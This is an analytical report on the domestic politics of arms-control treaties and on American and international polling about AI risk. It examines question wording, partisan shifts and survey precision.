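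Senators usually know less than the president about whether the other side will comply with a treaty. They therefore look for an endorsement, or "elite cue", from a colleague who specialises in defence and is typically more hawkish than they are. That colleague can ask for a concession in return, such as more military spending in an area that the treaty doesn't cover. Kreps and colleagues call this concession the ratification premium. Senators can trust the endorsement even when they know that the president made a concession to get it, because a hawkish specialist would demand far more to endorse a dangerous treaty.

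Nixon had to concede very little at home for the missile limits he negotiated with the Soviet Union in 1972. The military chiefs asked him to develop a new submarine and bomber, which his adviser Henry Kissinger later said the administration had been "determined to do anyway". The Senate approved each of the two agreements by 88 votes to 2.

Jimmy Carter, who had promised to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, had a harder time with the next treaty, SALT II. Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat whom other senators trusted on defence, wanted military spending to rise by 4 to 5% a year after inflation. Carter had asked for 3%. In December 1979 Carter gave way and announced an increase of about 4%. Two weeks later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter then withdrew the treaty from consideration.

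Barack Obama first promised $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons and eventually offered $85 billion over ten years. His officials contacted the Republican senator Jon Kyl at least 30 times to win his support for the New START treaty, but Kyl still opposed it. Another Republican senator, Bob Corker, endorsed it, as did former secretaries of state who had served five Republican presidents. Some on the left complained that a president who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons had agreed to rebuild the arsenal in exchange for a modest reduction.

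The case studies fit the model well, but there are only four, and they differ in more than the president's reputation. Carter's Senate, for example, had just seen a revolution in Iran and a dispute over Soviet troops in Cuba. Doves also do not always fail. Across the 15 agreements since 1945 that Kreps and colleagues list, the two parties' presidents did not differ significantly in how often they won approval, but they did differ in what they had to concede to get it.

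Polarisation increases what a Democratic president must offer to win senators' votes for a treaty. It widens the distance between him and the senators he needs, and it gives opponents a reason to deny him a victory whatever the treaty contains. In the model, a senator who sincerely fears the treaty behaves the same way as one who merely wants the president to lose. Researchers can't easily tell them apart in real votes either. Jeff Sessions, a Republican, said that a president who believed in a world without nuclear weapons could not be an effective negotiator. His statement could have reflected sincere doubt, political convenience or both.

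### What a divided country's promise is worth

Presidents who can't get the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty often make executive agreements or political promises instead, which their successors can leave more easily. Scholars have long argued that democracies have an advantage in making credible promises because voters, courts and opposition parties hold elected leaders to account. In *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, Myrick (2026) sees the move away from treaties as one way polarisation erodes that advantage.

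Myrick's main example is again the Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. As Putnam's theory predicts, disagreement at home can help a negotiator if opponents are demanding better terms. But during the talks, the Republican senator Tom Cotton warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next Republican president could easily reverse any deal, whatever its terms. The deal went ahead without bipartisan support, which in her view made it much less durable.

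Partisans tend to judge foreign policy by who carries it out, so voters may not punish a president for breaking a useful agreement. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine an international crisis. Half read about Kamala Harris as president and half about Donald Trump. People tended to approve of their own side's president and disapprove of the other side's for the same policy, and strong partisans did so most. She sees the same pattern in the 2026 war with Iran, which most Republicans supported although Trump had campaigned on staying out of such conflicts.

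Myrick's book on polarisation, as Duke University (2025) summarises it, argues that polarisation makes the United States a less reliable ally and a less credible adversary. The evidence is stronger for the claim about allies. Myrick (2022), in *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, surveyed 2,000 British adults and prompted some of them to think about American polarisation. Those prompted viewed the alliance more negatively, especially its long-term future, but didn't expect the United States to break its existing security promises. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran an experiment in several countries on trust in America's promise to defend its allies with nuclear weapons. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, division among the American public lowered that trust whichever party held the White House or Congress,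 so a change of government may not restore it.

Adversaries seem to react less to American polarisation. In *Domestic Polarization and International Rivalry*, Myrick and Wang (2024) reminded Chinese respondents of this polarisation and also examined how rival governments behaved after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Neither test produced robust evidence that division makes rivals more aggressive. That is reassuring about war, but arms control depends on a rival's willingness to give up weapons in exchange for a promise. Nobody has shown how often a government refuses such a bargain because it expects the next president to break it, and opinion surveys of the British public can't settle the question.

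### Would the public support a nuclear strike?

Many scholars believe that a "nuclear taboo", a moral revulsion against using nuclear weapons at all, has helped prevent their use since 1945. If so, public opinion would be a safeguard. Two American experiments cast doubt on this.

Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published the first, *Atomic Aversion*, in 2013. They told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria, and that the United States could destroy it with a conventional or a nuclear strike, either of which would kill about 1,000 civilians. They varied only the odds of success. When both strikes had a 90% chance of success, roughly a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 70%, nearly two-fifths did, and at 45% about half did. Most people thus chose largely by what would work. A sizeable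 minority still rejected the nuclear option when it was twice as likely to succeed, so revulsion still influenced some people.

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) used a scenario with far more deaths. In a July 2015 survey, Americans read that Iran had attacked a US aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and that the resulting war had reached a stalemate. The president could either invade, in which case 20,000 American soldiers would die, or bomb the city of Mashhad to force a surrender.

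| Attack on Mashhad | Preferred it to invasion | Would approve if the president ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 100,000 civilians killed | 56% | 59% |
| Nuclear, 2 million civilians killed | 48% | 60% |
| Conventional, 100,000 civilians killed | 67% | 68% |

*Each row is a separate group of respondents.*

People objected somewhat more to the nuclear bomb than to conventional bombing with the same death toll. But raising the death toll twentyfold lowered the preference for a nuclear strike by only eight points and did not lower approval, which fits other research that found people are numb to large numbers. Another group could also choose a compromise peace that left Iran's supreme leader with a religious role, but about 40% still preferred the nuclear bomb.

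Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino repeated such experiments in Britain, France and Israel for *Kettles of Hawks* (2022). The British and French answered much as Americans did, while Israelis were more willing to strike. However, reading about an imaginary war is very different from living through one, and the Iran experiment left most respondents with two terrible options. In *Still Taboo?*, Koch and Wells (2021) found that vivid information about what a nuclear explosion does to people reduced support for a nuclear strike.

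The same publics also say they want to get rid of nuclear weapons. Herzog (2026), in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy*, notes both findings in Western democracies. His international survey with Sukin and others confirmed that publics don't hold categorical views for or against nuclear weapons. People who want a world without them may still want to use them in a war they are losing. Politicians appear more willing to endorse a first strike on a country without nuclear weapons when they believe the public supports it. Public opinion matters less to them once an enemy has used a nuclear weapon.

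### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to within weeks of Biden's inauguration in 2021. Inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's part in the treaty, blaming American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would respect the limits.

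In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. Trump called this a good idea, but the two governments signed nothing before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Trump said that day that he would rather have experts work on a new and better treaty than extend the old one. The expiry left the world's two largest nuclear arsenals with no treaty limit on their size. Either country can now load stored warheads onto existing missiles, which is much quicker than building new missiles.

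The Senate would probably not be the main obstacle to a replacement signed by Trump. Republicans hold 53 seats in 2026, so if they all voted for it he would need 14 more votes, and Democrats have usually supported arms treaties regardless of which president signed them. He would first have to reach an agreement with Moscow. He has also wanted to include China, which has a much smaller but fast-growing arsenal and has refused to join.

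Few voters pressed either government to save the treaty, although few are happy about nuclear weapons. In a 2025 Pew survey, about seven in ten Americans said that their development had made the world less safe. Russians may be more pessimistic still. Rendall cites polls from 2015 to 2018 in which 75% to 80% of them said that a nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine and talk of nuclear war revived, Americans named inflation as their country's most serious problem, and an analysis of Russian social media found that users worried most about inflation and empty shelves.

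Rendall attributes this neglect partly to governments following one another's example. If other nuclear states seem to tolerate the situation, a leader will find it natural to do the same. Negotiations that set grand goals and miss them also let politicians appear to be doing something. Each public can also blame the other side. Russians have seen the United States as the main source of nuclear danger since at least the late 1990s.

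Rendall wants experts to stress that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run if nothing changes. But the campaign of the 1980s easily convinced people that war was likely, and he doubts that warnings alone will achieve much. He expects a technological or political innovation to solve the problem, if anything does. He thinks researchers should study how some regions, such as Western Europe, have made war between their members almost unthinkable.

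### Rivals or voters?

Many scholars of international politics would say that voters and parties matter little to arms control, because rival states sign treaties when the terms suit them and leave when they don't. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims governments have in arms talks: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Nixon combined all three in the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. If advantage is one of the aims, a treaty should fail when one side thinks it can do better without it, even if both publics approve.

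New START broke down after Russia suspended its participation over the war in Ukraine, and neither American party made it do so. The INF Treaty ended in a similar way in 2019, when the United States withdrew after the Obama and Trump administrations had both accused Russia of building a missile that the treaty banned. Putin doesn't face competitive elections, so American-style party division can't explain his part in either failure.

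Rendall thinks that rivalry between states explains less than its proponents suppose. He asks why states would accept an arrangement that will end in disaster if it lasts long enough, if they want security above all. He answers that states could disarm under an international government strong enough to enforce it, but they value their sovereignty more. A defender of the rivalry explanation can fairly reply that no state would trust its rivals to run such a government, so rivalry would still be the obstacle.

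The Senate's rejection of the test ban is harder to explain by rivalry, because America's main nuclear rival was ready to accept the same restriction. Russia ratified the treaty in 2000, after Britain and France had done so in 1998. Some senators had serious doubts about whether anyone could detect small secret tests and whether American warheads would stay reliable without testing. But those doubts don't explain why every Democrat who voted yes or no supported the treaty while 93% of Republicans opposed it. The public wasn't an obstacle either, since polls at the time found large majorities in favour.

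Domestic delay and foreign rivalry can also combine to damage arms control. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes that the Senate would have approved SALT II had it voted in August 1979. Senators instead spent the autumn bargaining over the defence budget and arguing about Soviet troops in Cuba, and by the new year the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The Senate's refusal to approve the test ban later gave Russia a reason to withdraw its own ratification. When Putin did so in November 2023, he said he was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty 27 years earlier and never ratified it.

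## What do people think about the risks of AI, and how firm are those opinions?

About seven in ten Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but the campaign for one didn't achieve it. In late 2026, polls on AI find similar or larger majorities in favour of caution. The question is whether this support is any firmer than support for the freeze was.

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, about eight in ten American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

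The dangers that worry most people are fairly ordinary. In an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without it. Human extinction came last of the five dangers reported, at 33%. People also tend to fear other people more than machines. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

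The table below gives the main recent poll results on extinction and the pace of AI development. It draws on the polls above, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a Reuters/Ipsos poll. It also includes a Politico poll summarised in Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) and a poll for the magazine The Argument presented in Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

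| Poll | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high risk" |
| Reuters/Ipsos | October 2026 | Voters | AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future | 62% agree |
| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
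| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Adults | Pace of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development | Most say slow down, very few say stop |
| Politico | September 2026 | Americans | A "real possibility" that AI could destroy humanity | 63% agree |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
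| Pew | 17–23 February 2026 | Adults | Pace at which AI is advancing, with "not sure" as an option | 63% too quickly, 19% right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |

*All samples are American. Questions without quotation marks are paraphrases.*

Democrats generally worry more than Republicans, but large numbers in both parties want caution.

### Choosing between two sets of rules

Most people would say they want AI to be safe, so a question about safety alone reveals little about their priorities. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked people to choose between competing proposals. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

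Respondents saw two imaginary proposals for regulating AI side by side. Each proposal had three features, and the survey software set each one at random:

- its purpose was to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation
- either government authorities or technology firms would write it
- it would apply at either the national or the international level

Respondents chose between two proposals and rated each from 1 to 7. They did this nine times, with three pairs each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before judging the proposals in each area, they read a short account of AI's benefits and risks there.

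This design, called a conjoint experiment, separates preferences that are usually mixed together. Someone may like a real safety law because their own government wrote it. In the experiment, safety proposals were no more likely than innovation proposals to come from a government, so if people chose them more often, the reason had to be safety. The design also avoids the problem of people agreeing with whatever a pollster suggests, because choosing one proposal means rejecting the other.

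People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. The preference is stronger than it looks. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice and each side won half the time by definition. If *s* is the share of wins for safety when the purposes differed, then

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × *s* = 56%

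which makes *s* about 61%. That is a clear preference, but well short of the 86% in Quinnipiac's September poll who supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The 61% is a share of choices and not of people. A minority who always pick safety could produce the same figure as a large majority who only lean towards it.

The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, and they varied by country.

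| Country | Safety or innovation? | Government or firms? | International or national? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No significant preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No significant preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No significant preference | International |
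| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Chinese respondents leaned towards safety, but chance could explain the result (p = 0.072). The last column matters most for joint action because the two publics that did not prefer international rules are those of China and the United States, which lead the world in AI. An agreement without these countries would leave out most of the developers it was meant to restrain. Lundgren and Tallberg point to similar findings on trade and the environment, where people's preferences follow their country's competitive position. The American result is still more promising for a negotiator than the Chinese one, because Americans had no clear preference, and people without one may accept a treaty if their leaders sign it.

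Respondents' views on safety depended on how risky, unpredictable and personally important they thought AI was, but not on their left-right ideology. Highly educated, high-income respondents in professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety than others did, though they still preferred it to innovation. Most legislators belong to that group, which may be one reason for a gap between the policies voters want and the policies they get.

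Lundgren and Tallberg included a trick question to catch inattentive respondents, and their results held when they dropped everyone who failed it. A more serious limitation is that the proposals stated no downsides that respondents would have to accept in return for safety, such as slower growth or another country's lead in AI.

People can be enthusiastic about AI and still support regulating it. Ipsos, which surveys attitudes to AI in 32 countries, finds that almost as many people say AI makes them excited as say it makes them nervous, and many say both. People in Asia and Latin America are more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to feel nervous. This regional difference fits the weak preference for safety in China and India. Yet when Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation at all, agreement was highest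 in China, Britain and the United States.

### "Could", "likely" and "high risk"

In 2026, between 27% and 73% of Americans appeared to fear that AI would end the human race, depending on the poll. Most of that range is probably due to how the questions were worded. The highest figure includes everyone who was at least somewhat concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, while the lowest includes only those who thought extinction was likely.

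These answers can all be sincere. In the surveys by Coleman and colleagues described earlier, the median American put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%. Someone who thinks AI alone poses a 5% risk can truthfully say that it could destroy humanity, that they are somewhat concerned, and that it probably won't happen. A campaigner who says the 73% expect a catastrophe is therefore misreading the poll, as is a sceptic who says the 67% who don't see a "high risk" of extinction aren't worried.

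Taken literally, even the lowest figure means that more than a quarter of American voters expect AI to wipe out humanity. Some of them may use "likely" loosely, and others may have answered without much thought.

### Do people have an opinion at all?

The political scientist Philip Converse studied a group of Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, many of them changed sides as if at random. He concluded that they had no settled opinion and had made up an answer on the spot. Survey researchers now call such an answer a non-attitude.

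Polls about AI are likely to pick up non-attitudes, or answers from people who have no real opinion, because many people know little about AI and pollsters ask about it constantly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in March, 19% of Americans said they knew "hardly anything" about AI. Yet 70% of that group said they were very or somewhat concerned about it, and only 4% gave no answer. Some of these answers must be guesses. But ignorance doesn't explain all of the concern. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 79% were very or somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was half in this group, compared with 31% among those who said they knew hardly anything.

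Offering a "not sure" option is another way to test how firm opinions are. Pew included one in its question about the pace of AI, and 16% chose it. Without that option, someone who answers online has to pick a side or skip the question, which Pew Research Center (2026) records as "no answer". Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a poll of registered voters from about the same time in which nearly everyone took a position. Six in ten said the use of AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow. The share who said "too quickly" was about the same as in Pew's survey, but the share who said the pace was right was about ten points higher. So most people who are unsure seem to be those who would otherwise have said the pace was fine.

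Offering a middle option has a similar effect. In an October 2026 ABC poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. Earlier that year, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 42% expected AI's effects on the country over the next decade to be negative and 17% expected them to be positive, while about four in ten gave neither answer. The comparison is rough because the dates and questions differ, but favourable views again fell much more than unfavourable ones when there was a middle option, which suggests that worry about AI is firmer than optimism.

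### The pull of "agree"

Some people agree with almost any statement because it is polite or saves effort. This agreement bias raises apparent support for whatever statement the pollster presents.

In October 2025, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 Americans about two opposite statements for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. The answers allow a rough estimate of people's bias towards agreeing with survey statements. While 45.4% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, only 34.6% disagreed that it would make life worse. If people were consistent, those figures would be about equal. Similarly, 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse, but only 25.9% disagreed that it would make life better. Each view therefore gained about ten points when people could express it by agreeing. Some of that difference may not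 be bias, because a person may think that AI will help in some ways and hurt in others. About three in ten people neither agreed nor disagreed with each statement.

Ten points would not overturn the largest majorities, but could change the result of a close question. It also makes one of the most quoted findings on AI risk harder to interpret. In July 2023, 70% of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction that the heads of AI companies had signed that May. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, note that only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same sentence in 2024. Voters may be more inclined than students to agree with a statement because a pollster reads it out. Students may also like AI more, or know more about the arguments against the statement, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

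### Who pays for the question

Groups that campaign for stricter AI rules pay for many of the polls that journalists quote. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress asked in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. It is hard to deny that people could use AI dangerously, so the more interesting result is that 37% didn't say yes.

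Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, reported that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. In September 2026, Quinnipiac, which has no stake in the issue, gave people four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Support for stopping seems to fall by half when people can choose something milder, even though the second poll followed a year of alarming news.

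But the same campaign group reported that nearly three-quarters of adults wanted slow, heavily regulated development, close to the 77% in Quinnipiac's poll who chose either stopping or slowing down. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to every alternative offered. Pollsters that don't campaign on AI get similar results. 65% of Americans told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 74% told Quinnipiac in March that it wasn't doing enough. Polls sponsored by campaign groups seem to reflect the general direction of opinion fairly well, but not the level of support for a particular, drastic policy.

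### Have opinions changed?

Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 44% | 55% | 53% |
| More good than harm | 38% | 34% | 34% |
| No opinion | 18% | 11% | 13% |

In the first year, the share of pessimists rose 11 points, while the share of optimists fell four and the share without an opinion fell seven. The simplest explanation is that many people were forming an opinion about AI for the first time, and most of them decided they didn't like it. Over the same period, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

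The answers then barely changed between March and September 2026, although people had heard warnings about rogue AI agents and calls from AI company leaders to slow down. Opinion might have settled, or a question about daily life might be a poor way to measure reactions to news about catastrophes.

Other long-running surveys show mixed results. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI became less positive in 2026 after improving for two years, and that young adults' views changed most. The few figures available suggest that fears about humanity's future have hardly changed. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed that AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), and the Reuters/Ipsos figure in October 2026 was 62%. The second poll surveyed voters and worded the question differently, so the similarity may be partly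 a coincidence.

The share of people worried about AI can stay the same while individuals change their minds, for example if a tenth of the public switches from worried to relaxed and another tenth switches the other way. Pollsters can detect this only by interviewing the same people again, as Converse did. Pew and Annenberg could readily re-interview people because both draw their samples from standing panels.

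People who are new to the arguments about AI risk can change their minds quickly, which suggests that their views are not firm. Kestin and Soares questioned 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard, at which Soares argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. The ten self-described experts barely changed their estimates. The audience had chosen to come and heard mainly one side, so the result is weak evidence about the public in general.

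### Falling behind China

Opponents of a slowdown, including Donald Trump, argue that it would let China take the lead. When pollsters include this argument in a question, the majority for caution shrinks, but how much depends on how they present it.

Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage the risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In September 2026, Politico's pollsters instead asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Respondents were split, although 63% thought there was a real possibility that AI would destroy humanity.

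Both questions mention foreign competition, but only the second includes the possibility that the United States may lose its lead by being cautious. Fox respondents could choose care and assume that the country would stay ahead anyway. The two polls were nine months apart and sampled different people, so wording may not explain the whole difference. Still, the eight-in-ten figure is best read as support for caution when it has no particular downside.

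When the AP-NORC poll asked Americans to rate the government's priorities on AI one by one, slightly under half called competing with China highly important, compared with eight in ten for human control. Here too, people don't seem very keen to beat China on AI, though many are unwilling to fall behind it.

In the CBS poll, most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. These views conflict only if China doesn't slow down too, since the United States could keep its lead if both countries did. The nuclear freeze campaign won its large majorities by demanding that both superpowers stop. None of the questions quoted here mentions a slowdown that China would join, so they measure support for having the United States provide a global public good alone while China contributes nothing. Olson's theory predicts low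 support for that, and low support wouldn't show that the public would reject a treaty.

### Worried, but about other things first

Pollsters for The Argument asked voters whether AI was likely to cause human extinction and which two issues mattered most to them. While 27% thought extinction was likely, only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The voters who thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two made up 25% of all voters, or more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

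Probably not all of them had weighed human extinction against food prices and decided that food mattered more. Some probably answered the question about extinction without having a real opinion on it. Others may think nothing can be done, like many of the people Norgaard met in Norway. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and said of where the technology might lead, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

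AI ranks much higher when people rate their fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes a spring survey by Chapman University in which AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war. AI hurting the economy came seventh. But respondents say how much each thing frightens them, so they can be frightened of everything on the list. Asking people to name two issues is the better guide to salience because they must leave the rest out, as voters do when choosing between candidates. The Chapman result also concerns politics and the economy, so it doesn't show that the public ranks extinction near the top of its worries.

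People hold much firmer views on data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. In the October ABC poll, 66% of Americans opposed building more of them in the country and 72% opposed one in their own community. This would fit the earlier suggestion that people direct their fear at whatever they can block. But in March, Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Fear of AI wasn't an option, and until a pollster includes it, nobody can say how much of the opposition to data centres is opposition to AI.

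### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics of AI companies think that warnings about extinction do harm, whether or not they are true. They argue that public attention is limited, and that every headline about the end of humanity makes people care less about existing problems such as discrimination by algorithms and false information.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its present harms or potential benefits. The researchers then asked everyone how much various dangers worried them.

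Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, they worried much more about present harms than about extinction. The October 2026 ABC poll found a similar order, with jobs and hacking far ahead of extinction, even after a summer of warnings from AI companies.

The experiments are good evidence that worrying about one AI risk doesn't make readers worry less about another, but they don't test whether attention to one risk displaces attention to another in newsrooms or legislatures. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't use it to discuss discrimination, even if its members worry about both. Critics who are mainly concerned about lawmakers' time could therefore accept Hoes and Gilardi's findings and still object to the attention given to extinction.

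## Is AI becoming a party issue?

Until 2025, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did, but by the summer of 2026 Democrats worried more. The change did not show in the national figures because worry had risen among Democrats about as much as it had fallen among Republicans.

Every year since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The wording has stayed the same, so it can't explain changes in the answers. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the results by party, counting independents with the party they lean towards.

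| Year | Republicans | Democrats | More worried party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 points |
| 2022 | 45% | 31% | Republicans, by 14 |
| 2023 | 59% | 46% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2024 | 55% | 46% | Republicans, by 9 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | Democrats, by 1 |
| 2026 | 49% | 56% | Democrats, by 7 |

*Share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.*

The share of all adults concerned about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. Over that period, concern rose from 45% to 63% among liberal Democrats and fell 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Zaller's theory of elite cues predicts this pattern, in which committed partisans divide first.

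Party switching seems unlikely to explain why the parties moved in opposite directions while the total held steady. Worried Republicans and unworried Democrats swapping parties would produce that pattern, but about one person in ten in each party would have had to switch within three years, which seems far too many. Switching alone also can't explain the answers on jobs. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 58% to 75%, while the Republican share slipped from 70% to 68%. The national share rose by seven points, which switching can't cause, so some Democrats must have changed their minds.

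Age may account for part of the shift, since younger voters lean Democratic. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The published figures don't separate the effect of age from that of party.

### What changed in 2025?

Donald Trump's return to the presidency is the most obvious possible explanation for the change in partisan attitudes. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in 2024, under Joe Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026 the figures were 61% and 74%. Partisans tend to trust a government more when their own side runs it. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily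 life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, while 36% trusted the United States.

Democrats also lost confidence in AI companies, which the change of president explains less directly. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats doubted that American companies would develop AI responsibly. Two years later, 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats did. The Axios Harris survey of company reputations shows a similar change. According to The Washington Times (2026), OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The scores of Nvidia, Meta and X also shifted further in the same direction. Anthropic, which the survey included for the first time in 2026, had a gap of only one point, although the Trump administration had ordered federal agencies to stop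 using its products. The newspaper also reports that Democrats have almost no favourable view of AI companies, which is hard to reconcile with the 35% of them who said their opinion of AI had improved in the past year.

Democrats may have come to associate the AI industry with Trump, or they may have read more about layoffs. Showing people the same AI proposal under different party labels could help separate these explanations. Myrick's experiment on China did this with a foreign threat. A warning from the Trump administration worried Republicans but left Democrats' views unchanged. If people responded to AI in the same way, Trump's description of AI warnings as a "hoax" would reassure Republicans but not affect Democrats, and Democrats' increased worry would need another explanation.

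### Real gaps and chance gaps

In the AP-NORC poll of September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. A poll is only a sample, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than 22 points. Suppose the pollsters had interviewed 700 people from each party, all chosen by simple random sampling. The margin of error on the gap, at the usual 95% level, is

1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 700 + 0.54 × 0.46 / 700) = 0.049

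or about 5 points. The true gap would probably lie between 17 and 27 points, so it is real. The same calculation for 50% and 51% gives a margin of just over 5 points, so a one-point gap would be noise. Nobody could tell from such a poll which party was more worried.

Real polls are less precise than this because pollsters have to weight the answers to make the sample resemble the population. The May 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026) had 412 Republicans and 486 Democrats, with margins of error of 5.9 and 5.8 points, compared with 4.8 and 4.4 under simple random sampling. The margin of error for a gap between the parties in that poll is about 8 points, so a 22-point gap is still much larger than the margin.

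Pew's seven-point gap in 2026 would not clear that threshold, but it is probably real too, because Pew interviewed 3,488 people. If about 1,600 belonged to each party, and weighting increased the error by 29%, the figure implied by the design of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the margin of error on the gap would be about 4.5 points.

### Agreement on control, division on pace

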